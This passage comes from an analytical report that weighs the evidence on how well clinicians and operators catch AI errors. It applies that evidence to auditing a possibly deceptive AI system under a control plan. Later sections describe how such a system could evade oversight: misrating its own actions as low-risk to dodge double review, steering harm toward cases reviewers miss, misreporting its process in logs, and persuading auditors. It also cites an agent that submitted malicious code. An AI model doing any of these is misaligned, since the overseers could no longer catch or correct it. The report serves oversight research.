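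A randomly chosen group of physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and a score and traffic-light colour for the recommendation at hand, based on the average rating given by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who did not see these cues (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. But a green light may also have encouraged physicians to use sound advice, so part of the gain could have come from the other three cases. Because the trial tested both cues together, it can't show which one helped.

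A reviewer should need only seconds to read a number and a colour. The bigger problem is that she may relax when the light is green. Suppose she catches 60 percent of errors without the light, but with it she catches 80 percent of those marked red and only 30 percent of those marked green. If the models mark 80 percent of errors red, she catches 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70 percent overall. If they mark only 40 percent red, she catches 50 percent, fewer than she would without the light.

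With these invented figures, the light helps only if it marks more than 60 percent of errors red. In the test of language models on clinical texts described earlier, the best set-up detected about half of the wrong statements and 8 percent of the omissions. A light with that performance would make this reviewer worse, especially at noticing omissions.

The format of the AI's explanation can also affect reviewers' accuracy. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists review 20 patient cases each. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice, according to HealthManagement's *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*. A clearer explanation adds little work for the reviewer, but she still has to check it against the patient's record or images.

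### Telling the reviewer who is responsible

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested whether statements about who is responsible for a diagnosis affect its accuracy. Liu and Wu randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, which left 24 in each group. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases and rated their confidence, then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis. If it differed from theirs, they could revise their answer.

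One group read that the physician was fully responsible for the result, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third group received reminders about responsibility when their diagnosis differed from ChatGPT's, an arrangement Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility. The control group received none of these messages. In the table, the confidence gap is the difference between a physician's confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, so a smaller gap is better.

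| Group | Final diagnoses correct | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminder when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group (confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). An on-screen statement assigning full responsibility made no detectable difference, but the threat of a lawsuit would be much more frightening. Shared responsibility clearly widened the confidence gap, but the fall in accuracy could be due to chance (P = 0.07).

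Liu and Wu planted no errors in the advice. The groups' first diagnoses were about equally accurate, so the differences arose when physicians revised them. Physicians who got reminders agreed with ChatGPT more often than the control group did, and also changed their answers more often. They may have gained accuracy by accepting good advice rather than by rejecting bad advice, and only rejecting bad advice would help an auditor.

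The gap of 0.040 is also surprisingly small, because with ten cases per physician, even well-judged confidence would usually differ from the share of correct answers by about 0.1 through chance alone. The result needs replication before a hospital relies on it.

A reminder triggered by disagreement takes little time once the physician has made her own diagnosis. It can't help when she and the AI make the same mistake, because nothing triggers it. Liu and Wu also warn that alert fatigue could make the reminders less effective over time.

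### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring, so a reviewer who writes down her own answer first should be harder to mislead. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group of 27 saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

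Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85 percent, and those who saw it second scored 82 percent, up from 75 percent before they saw it. The 3.0-point difference between the two orders was not significant (confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher.

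This is weak evidence against forming a view first in an audit, because audits matter most when the AI is wrong. Here the AI alone averaged 87 percent and the researchers had not planted any errors, so staying close to its answer was usually a good strategy.

Having physicians answer before they see the AI's answer also leaves a record of what they thought. With that record, Everett and colleagues found that scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 percent of cases after physicians consulted the AI and fell in 8 percent. A hospital that shows reviewers the AI's answer from the start can't tell when that answer has led them away from a correct one.

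Physicians who answered first took 688 seconds per case and the others took 631, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. An extra minute and a half would be a much greater burden for an auditor who has four and a half minutes per order.

Anchoring also affected the AI. Everett and colleagues told it to disregard the physician's answer, but its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases when it was given that answer first, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A hospital that wants independent opinions from a physician and an AI has to withhold each one's answer from the other until both answers are final.

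*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of breast screening in practice that covered 461,818 women at 12 sites in Germany. Radiologists using the AI-supported viewer first read each mammogram without marks on the image. If they called it unsuspicious but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert showed them where to look again.

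The viewer showed this alert 2,233 times among 260,739 women screened with AI support. Radiologists changed their assessment 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses that Eisemann and colleagues say would otherwise have been missed. Scans that the AI rated highly suspicious took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 for scans it left unclassified, but so few women's scans set off an alert that the total extra reading time was small. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 dismissed alerts pointed to a real cancer.

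In this arrangement the software catches the radiologist's mistakes. A control plan could do the same by having separate screening software flag doubtful approvals after the auditor has decided. That would help only with errors the software can detect.

### Two reviewers for one case

If two reviewers each catch 60 percent of harmful cases and their misses are independent, both would miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of those cases, so together they would catch 84 percent. Independence here means that a case one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other.

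Reviewers often miss the same cases, perhaps because they had the same training or because they all lack the information that would reveal the mistake. The table shows the effect of these shared misses if each of two reviewers catches 60 percent overall but neither can recognise some harmful cases.

| Harmful cases neither can recognise | Each catches, of the remaining cases | Pair catches, of all harmful cases |
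|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 84% |
| 10% | 67% | 80% |
| 20% | 75% | 75% |
| 30% | 86% | 69% |
| 40% | 100% | 60% |

In the last row, the second reviewer adds nothing. Measuring each reviewer's sensitivity separately would not reveal this, since that sensitivity is 60 percent in every row. To detect it, a hospital would have to give both reviewers the same seeded test cases and count how many both missed.

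Two reviewers who read the same AI-written summary both lack the information it leaves out. Their reviews are even less independent if the second reviewer can see that the first approved the case. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that German screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and still found only about 70 to 72 percent of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

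A second reviewer also doubles the time per case. The hospital in the earlier worked example had time for 80 reviews a day. If it chose actions at random and had two people review each one, it would cover 40 actions a day. It would then catch 30 percent fewer harmful actions than with 80 single reviews, even if the two reviewers' misses were independent.

With a ranked list, whether single or double review catches more depends on how many of the harmful actions are near the top. The 80 single reviews covered 70 percent of the harmful actions, and reviewers caught 60 percent of those, or 42 percent overall. Two independent reviewers would catch 84 percent of the harmful actions they both checked, so double review of the top 40 would match this if those 40 included half of all harmful actions (0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42). If the pair caught only 75 percent because they tended to miss the same actions,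 the top 40 would have to include 56 percent.

A second reviewer also increases false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 10 percent of harmless cases, independently of each other, at least one of them will flag 19 percent. In PRAIM, when either radiologist was suspicious, both discussed the case with a head radiologist. They discussed 11.8 percent of women and recalled 4.2 percent for further tests. These discussions spare many women unnecessary tests, but they take the time of at least three radiologists, who can also talk a colleague out of a correct suspicion.

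An AI system can sometimes replace the second reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which one radiologist with AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). In a control plan, the AI reviewer would have to make different errors from the system it reviews.

### Letting AI decide where radiologists spend their time

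The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

About 90 percent of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If the rest went to two, 100 women would need 90 + 2 × 10 = 110 readings, instead of the 200 needed when two radiologists read every scan. This roughly accounts for the 44 percent reduction in readings mentioned earlier.

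People who run a screening programme also need to know which cancers it missed. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported reading was at most 20 percent worse.

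ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12 percent reduction, but the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18 percent. It gives the underlying counts:

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
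| Share found at screening | 81% | 74% |

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those without it, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. The women were randomly assigned to two similar groups, so some of the additional cancers would probably have surfaced only after those two years, or never. Part of the rise in sensitivity therefore reflects finding cancers earlier or finding harmless ones, rather than missing fewer dangerous ones.

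PRAIM also found a higher detection rate with AI, at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6 percent (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). Recall rates were similar. The study was not randomised, and radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. Some used it for scans the AI had tagged as normal and opened the harder ones in other software, so Eisemann and colleagues had to correct for this statistically. They have not yet reported interval cancers.

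Radiologists read scans tagged "normal" in a median of 16 seconds, about half the time they spent on unclassified ones. Eisemann and colleagues also calculate a larger, hypothetical saving of 56.7 percent, which assumes that nobody reads the tagged scans.

The tag may also have made radiologists less careful. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 women whose scans the AI had tagged as normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the other group, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. Both cancer counts are small, and the radiologists' choice of viewer could explain some of the difference. Interval cancers should show whether the tag led radiologists to miss cancers.

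All of these savings depend on the AI system's risk score reflecting its actual estimate of the risk. Even then, the score is sometimes wrong. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that, in Norwegian data, the highest score went to 87 to 94 percent of the cancers that radiologists detected at screening, but to only about 45 percent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have had one reader instead of two.

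Mammography software has no stake in the outcome and scores images that it did not produce. An AI system that rated the risk of its own actions would be scoring its own work, and it might have aims that the score affects. Suppose honest scores would send 90 of 100 harmful actions to two reviewers and 10 to one. If each reviewer catches 60 percent of the harmful actions they see, and their misses are independent, they catch about 82 in total. If the system rates all 100 as low-risk, each action gets one reviewer and the reviewers catch 60. They catch fewer still if they hurry through low-risk cases, and none if those cases go unread.

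A control plan would therefore need a score from a separate source, as well as the random reviews discussed earlier. It would also need a measure like the interval-cancer count, so that the hospital eventually learns which harmful actions the score and the reviewers missed.

### Reviewing as a separate job

A hospital can also make review somebody's main task instead of fitting it between patients, as Kaiser Permanente did with the remote nurses who screened its alerts. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this for text consultations conducted by an AI system. Google's g-AMIE questioned patients but was instructed not to give individual medical advice. It then wrote a structured note and a draft message with a diagnosis and plan, which a physician could edit, approve or replace with a follow-up consultation.

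Twenty physicians with a median of 12 years' experience reviewed consultations in which actors played patients from 60 scenarios. Each physician worked after the conversation, at a time of their choosing, with the full transcript beside the note. The researchers told the physicians to act as if they were responsible for the outcome, and didn't tell them whether an AI system or a clinician had conducted the consultation.

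Review took about 40 percent less physician time than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician could review about 17 AI-led consultations in the time it takes to conduct 10. The saving is useful, but small for a system that can hold thousands of conversations at once.

The physicians approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Their edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in only 4 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Independent physicians rated the reviewers' decisions favourably in just half of the cases. In the other half, the usual problem was that the reviewers had not edited the notes appropriately.

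Vedadi and colleagues planted no errors, and g-AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in about 82 percent of scenarios, so reviewers had limited room to improve on it. Still, experienced reviewers with the transcript, a purpose-built screen and no patients waiting made the diagnosis worse more often than they made it better. In 6 of the 60 consultations, g-AMIE gave individual medical advice before any physician had reviewed the case, despite instructions not to.

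### Checking only the first decisions

Utah is testing staged review, in which physicians check an AI system's early decisions closely and later ones less. In the pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The 12-month pilot began in January 2026 and covers nearly 200 common medicines, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions*.

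Published accounts of the review stages differ. Healthesystems says physicians review the first 250 patients' prescriptions before they are sent, and the next 1,000 patients' prescriptions afterwards. Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the same threshold and adds that reviewers then sample about 10 percent of prescriptions at random.

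The first stage protects patients most, because a physician can stop a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. But 250 decisions are too few to establish that harm is rare. If reviewers who catch 60 percent of harmful renewals found none in 250, the upper 95 percent bound on the rate of harmful renewals, calculated as in the previous section, would be 3/(250 × 0.6), or 2 percent. After 1,250 reviews with no harm found, it would be 0.4 percent.

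With 10 percent sampling, the same reviewers would find 6 percent of harmful renewals, some of them after patients had started taking the drug. A late review can still stop the treatment. It also provides evidence of how the system behaves after an update, which is hard to predict from the first 250 decisions.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports on how often doctors agree with the AI. A high rate may mean that the AI is accurate or that doctors approve whatever it recommends. The draft also protects doctors who act only as the named prescriber from certain disciplinary action by the state's licensing division, although injured patients can still take legal action against Doctronic.

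About three months after launch, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every prescription renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with clinicians as posing at most "minor-to-moderate risk".

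In April 2026 the Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that every refill needs a clinical reassessment and that the state had not consulted the board. If the board is right about reassessment, physicians would have to keep reviewing every renewal, and the AI would save them time only if checking its work is quicker than doing the work themselves.

### How strong is the evidence for each remedy?

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they work as intended, with results from practice above those from simulations.

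| Remedy | Best evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides which scans get two readers | Practice: randomised trial with over 100,000 women | 44% less reading, more cancers found, interval cancers within the set margin |
| AI alert after the reader's own judgement | Practice: observational study | 204 cancers found after 2,233 alerts |
| Two independent reviewers | Practice: routine in European breast screening | About 70–74% of cancers found; gain over one reader depends on shared misses |
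| Warning about doubtful advice | Simulation: randomised trial with planted errors, preprint | Scores up 7.6 points |
| Reminder of responsibility on disagreement | Simulation: randomised trial without planted errors | Accuracy up 12.5 points |
| Own view before the AI's | Simulation: randomised trial without planted errors | No significant difference in overall score |
| Asynchronous review as a separate job | Simulation: 60 scenarios with actors | 40% less physician time; edits improved 4 diagnoses and worsened 13 |
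| Close review of the first decisions only | Practice: pilot still in its first stage after three months | No robust evidence of benefit |

Seeded test cases are the most direct way to measure reviewers' sensitivity. They would rank near the bottom as a way to motivate reviewers, because the payment scheme has been tested only on simulated reviewers.

Ranking these studies by relevance to AI control would change their order. MASAI provides the strongest evidence in the table, but its finding, that radiologists and software together find cancers efficiently, is less relevant to control. The nudge trial is much smaller and not yet peer-reviewed, but it is the only trial in the table in which researchers planted errors in the AI's advice and tested a way to make physicians less likely to accept them.

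A hospital that combines several remedies can't simply add up their gains, because the remedies may catch some of the same errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 of 100 errors, a warning light would help her catch 10 more, and a second reviewer would catch 24 of the 40 she misses. With both remedies, the total would reach 94 only if the second reviewer caught none of the 10 errors the light reveals. If the second reviewer caught all 10, the total would be 84, the same as without the light.

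## Does evidence about ordinary errors apply to an AI system that may be deceptive?

Most of what researchers know about how well clinicians and operators check AI comes from systems that made ordinary mistakes. Applying it to AI control takes an argument like this:

1. Clinicians and operators miss many ordinary errors in automated output.
2. Auditing a system that may be deceptive is a similar task.
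3. So they would probably miss many of its harmful actions too.

A deceptive system, in this sense, is a misaligned one that gives people a false picture of what it is doing.

The evidence on how often reviewers catch ordinary errors is good for clinicians, who caught between about 20% and 90% of them in experiments, and thinner for operators. It is doubtful whether this evidence applies to a deceptive AI system, and estimates based on it could be too high or too low. A deceptive system might be harder to check than a faulty one, but an organisation that suspects deception can also design its audits far better than hospitals design their pop-up alerts.

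### People who supervise AI agents

The nearest comparison is probably with people who supervise AI agents, since they judge actions and finished work they did not produce. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic programming skills each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it broke a written requirement but still passed the check. Participants had read beforehand that the check covered only basic functionality.

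They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows that few of them had simply trusted the automatic check.

| How far participants got | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking of their own | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
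| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop was from checking at all to checking something relevant to the defect. In one task, the code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Similarly, a doctor who checks only the allergies in a patient's record would miss a kidney problem.

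These were short exercises with planted defects and nothing at stake, and most participants were intermediate programmers. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects, compared with 17 percent for the six beginners.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6 percent of the actions that overreached. They stopped 79 percent of the attempts to announce publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12 percent of the calls to the airport to confirm a flight. Many of them may have thought the call was useful, so the 59.6 percent partly measures what people were willing to permit.

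Another group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the overreaching actions. They mostly told the assistant to ask them each time, and when it asked, they approved two thirds of those actions. People in every group reported feeling in control. Yan worked alone, without an ethics review, and the simulated day had no real consequences. But the study was preregistered, and participants felt more in control than their blocking of overreach justified, which matches the programmers' misplaced confidence.

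### Approval fatigue

Agents often ask for permission many times in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Only 3 of the 16 agent users in a study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they read such requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

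Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. The company hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, its programming agent, and partway through each session replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

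Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic classifier, so it had a commercial interest in low figures. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own code was at risk. But the decline within sessions is harder to explain by low stakes alone, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

An approval request can also be hard to judge, even for someone who reads it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched approvals off, and in 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

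Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of agents erodes the abilities people need to supervise them. If they are right, a measurement of reviewers' sensitivity this year would overstate their sensitivity next year. But this is a position paper, and the colonoscopy studies show that such a loss is hard to establish even for one well-defined skill.

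### Why a deceptive system could be harder to audit

A deceptive AI system might try to avoid detection, unlike a speech recogniser that drops a word. The deceptive system's harmful actions could then fall more often among the cases that reviewers recognise least well, and reviewers' average sensitivity would overstate how many of those actions they catch.

Suppose 90 of every 100 ordinary errors are fairly obvious and reviewers catch 65 percent of those, while the other 10 are subtle and reviewers catch 15 percent. Overall, they catch 60 percent of ordinary errors. If the system's harmful actions all resemble the subtle errors, reviewers would catch only 15 percent of them, and testing reviewers on typical errors would not reveal this lower rate, however many were used.

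Reviewers can catch a much larger share of problems in easy cases than in hard ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 75 percent of the silent defects in one task and 8 percent in another, although each figure comes from only about a dozen attempts. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers rejected 137 of those 937, or 15 percent, but only 6 of the 116 that the classifier let through, or 5 percent. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to catch. A hospital should therefore expect its reviewers to have lower sensitivity in randomly chosen audits than in flagged cases.

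However, a deceptive system could misjudge what reviewers notice. Only some actions would serve its aims, and those may be more conspicuous than a typical slip. Nobody has measured whether clinicians would catch such actions more or less often than ordinary errors. A hospital could at least report sensitivity separately for each type of seeded test case, and include types that its own experts designed to be difficult.

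A second problem is that reviewers often rely on records that the system itself produced. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One participant was ordering a pizza with extras. The agent's log showed that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart on the website contained two. This was an ordinary malfunction, and the participant could have caught it by glancing at the cart.

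In the last of the three studies, 12 participants found errors faster with a redesigned display, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked "reasonable".

When a system is faulty, a reasonable-looking process is at least weak evidence that the result is sound, but it is much weaker evidence if the system may be misrepresenting what it did. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and in which their reports concealed failures. An auditor would have to start from sources the system can't write to, which doctors can often access but operators usually can't.

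### Could the system talk an auditor round?

If auditors read the system's justifications or question it about a case, its persuasiveness matters too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four preregistered experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

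The strongest human persuaders in that experiment were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and were paid to prepare. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did (confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

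The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05).

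Persuading an auditor differs from persuading the public. The participants gave opinions on policy in online surveys, usually with no correct answer to look up and nothing to lose by changing their minds. An auditor decides whether a dose suits a patient, can open the record, and knows that the system may be misleading her. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could try to influence its auditors, but they did not test this, and we can't infer from a shift of a few points on an opinion scale how far an auditor's sensitivity would fall.

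Knowledge may not protect an auditor much. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones. The AI's persuasive effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points within months, but a reviewer who decides within minutes would act before it faded. A hospital could reduce the risk cheaply by limiting the length of the system's explanations, or by not letting auditors discuss the case with it.

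### Why an audit could go better than an alert

Many of the failures above happened while reviewers were trying to do other work. For example, permission requests interrupted the testers' programming. Dedicated auditors could instead work through a short list of suspicious cases.

Two results suggest that giving reviewers fewer, larger decisions and more time for each would help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of individual permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Users may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because they caught an error, but the figures suggest that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognised the silent defect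 and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference overstates what longer checking would achieve.

Suspicion also helps. Halfway through the session, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent, though the number of people who checked hardly changed. They chose more relevant checks and understood the results better. Practice may explain part of this, but one participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. An auditor in a control plan would know from the start that there might be one.

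It is less clear that suspicion lasts. When a silent defect came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it is worrying because auditors might approve hundreds of sound orders between harmful ones.

Full records give auditors another advantage. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems of several agents. In 72 percent, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. A person reading the whole record might have acted on it. However, an AI model annotated the runs, and the errors were ordinary ones in records that nobody had reason to distrust.

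People have also stopped an agent that did try to mislead them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes how a software maintainer refused malicious code that an agent under test had submitted to a public project. However, the institute called the margin narrow in several of its cases.

None of these studies tested trained auditors on well-chosen cases from a deceptive system. When review is organised in the same way, the share of ordinary errors that reviewers catch is more likely to overestimate than underestimate the share they would catch from a deceptive system. But a dedicated audit team may catch more errors, even from a deceptive system, than figures from interrupted, overloaded reviewers suggest.

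### One catch in several attempts

An auditor who misses most harmful actions could still be useful, because one confirmed case might lead the hospital to withdraw the system. Suppose the system attempts *k* harmful actions. With coverage *c* and sensitivity *s*, a reviewer catches any given action with probability *cs* and misses it with probability 1 − *cs*. If the attempts are independent, she misses all *k* of them with probability (1 − *cs*)ᵏ, so

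*probability of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − cs)ᵏ*

With a coverage of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.4, *cs* is 0.2. Over ten attempts, the probability of at least one catch is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89, which is high for a review process that lets four out of five harmful actions through. On average, four harmful actions would go ahead before the first catch.

The formula fails if misses are correlated. A reviewer who misses a harmful attempt because her attention lapsed may still catch the next one. But if she lacks the knowledge or information to recognise a certain kind of harm, she will miss it every time, and so will a second reviewer with the same gap. The average *cs* is 0.2 throughout the table, and only the correlation between misses varies. In the middle column, reviewers can never recognise half of the kinds of harm, they catch the other half with probability 0.4, and the system attempts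 only one kind.

| Attempts | Independent misses | Half of the kinds unrecognisable | All attempts share the same fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% | 20% |

In the middle column, attempts beyond the tenth add almost nothing. The easiest and hardest defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study illustrate the same point. With a coverage of 0.5, reviewers would catch at least one of ten harmful actions 99 percent of the time if each were as recognisable as the easiest defect. If each were as hard to recognise as the hardest defect, they would catch at least one only about a third of the time, even if the misses were independent.

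Catching a wrong action also has to lead staff to withdraw the system. A doctor who cancels a wrong dose will normally assume that the software made an ordinary mistake, and if it makes such mistakes every day, she will usually be right. If staff investigate thoroughly enough to recognise one in four caught actions as a sign of misalignment, the chance of discovering the problem falls from 20 to 5 percent per attempt, and from 89 to 40 percent over ten attempts. Withdrawing the system after any error would avoid this, but no hospital could then keep an imperfect system running for long.

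Cancelling the action and letting the system carry on may not be enough either. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. Returning the agent to its earlier state would have solved the problem in 35 of them, but in 56 the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

Finally, the value of repeated chances depends on surviving the early misses. Let *q* be the share of harmful actions that do irreversible harm if they go ahead. On each attempt, the reviewer catches the action with probability *cs*, or it does irreversible harm with probability (1 − *cs*)*q*, or it does reversible harm and the system tries again. If the attempts are independent and continue until one of the first two outcomes occurs, then

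*probability of a catch before any irreversible harm = cs / (cs + (1 − cs)q)*

With *cs* at 0.2, this probability is 96 percent if one in 100 harmful actions is irreversible, 71 percent if one in ten is, and 20 percent if all are, the same as for a single attempt. A hospital can lower *q* by restricting the system to actions that staff have time to reverse, such as orders that a nurse will not carry out until the next day. A command centre can do the same for much of its planning, but an operator can't reverse a shot once it has been fired.
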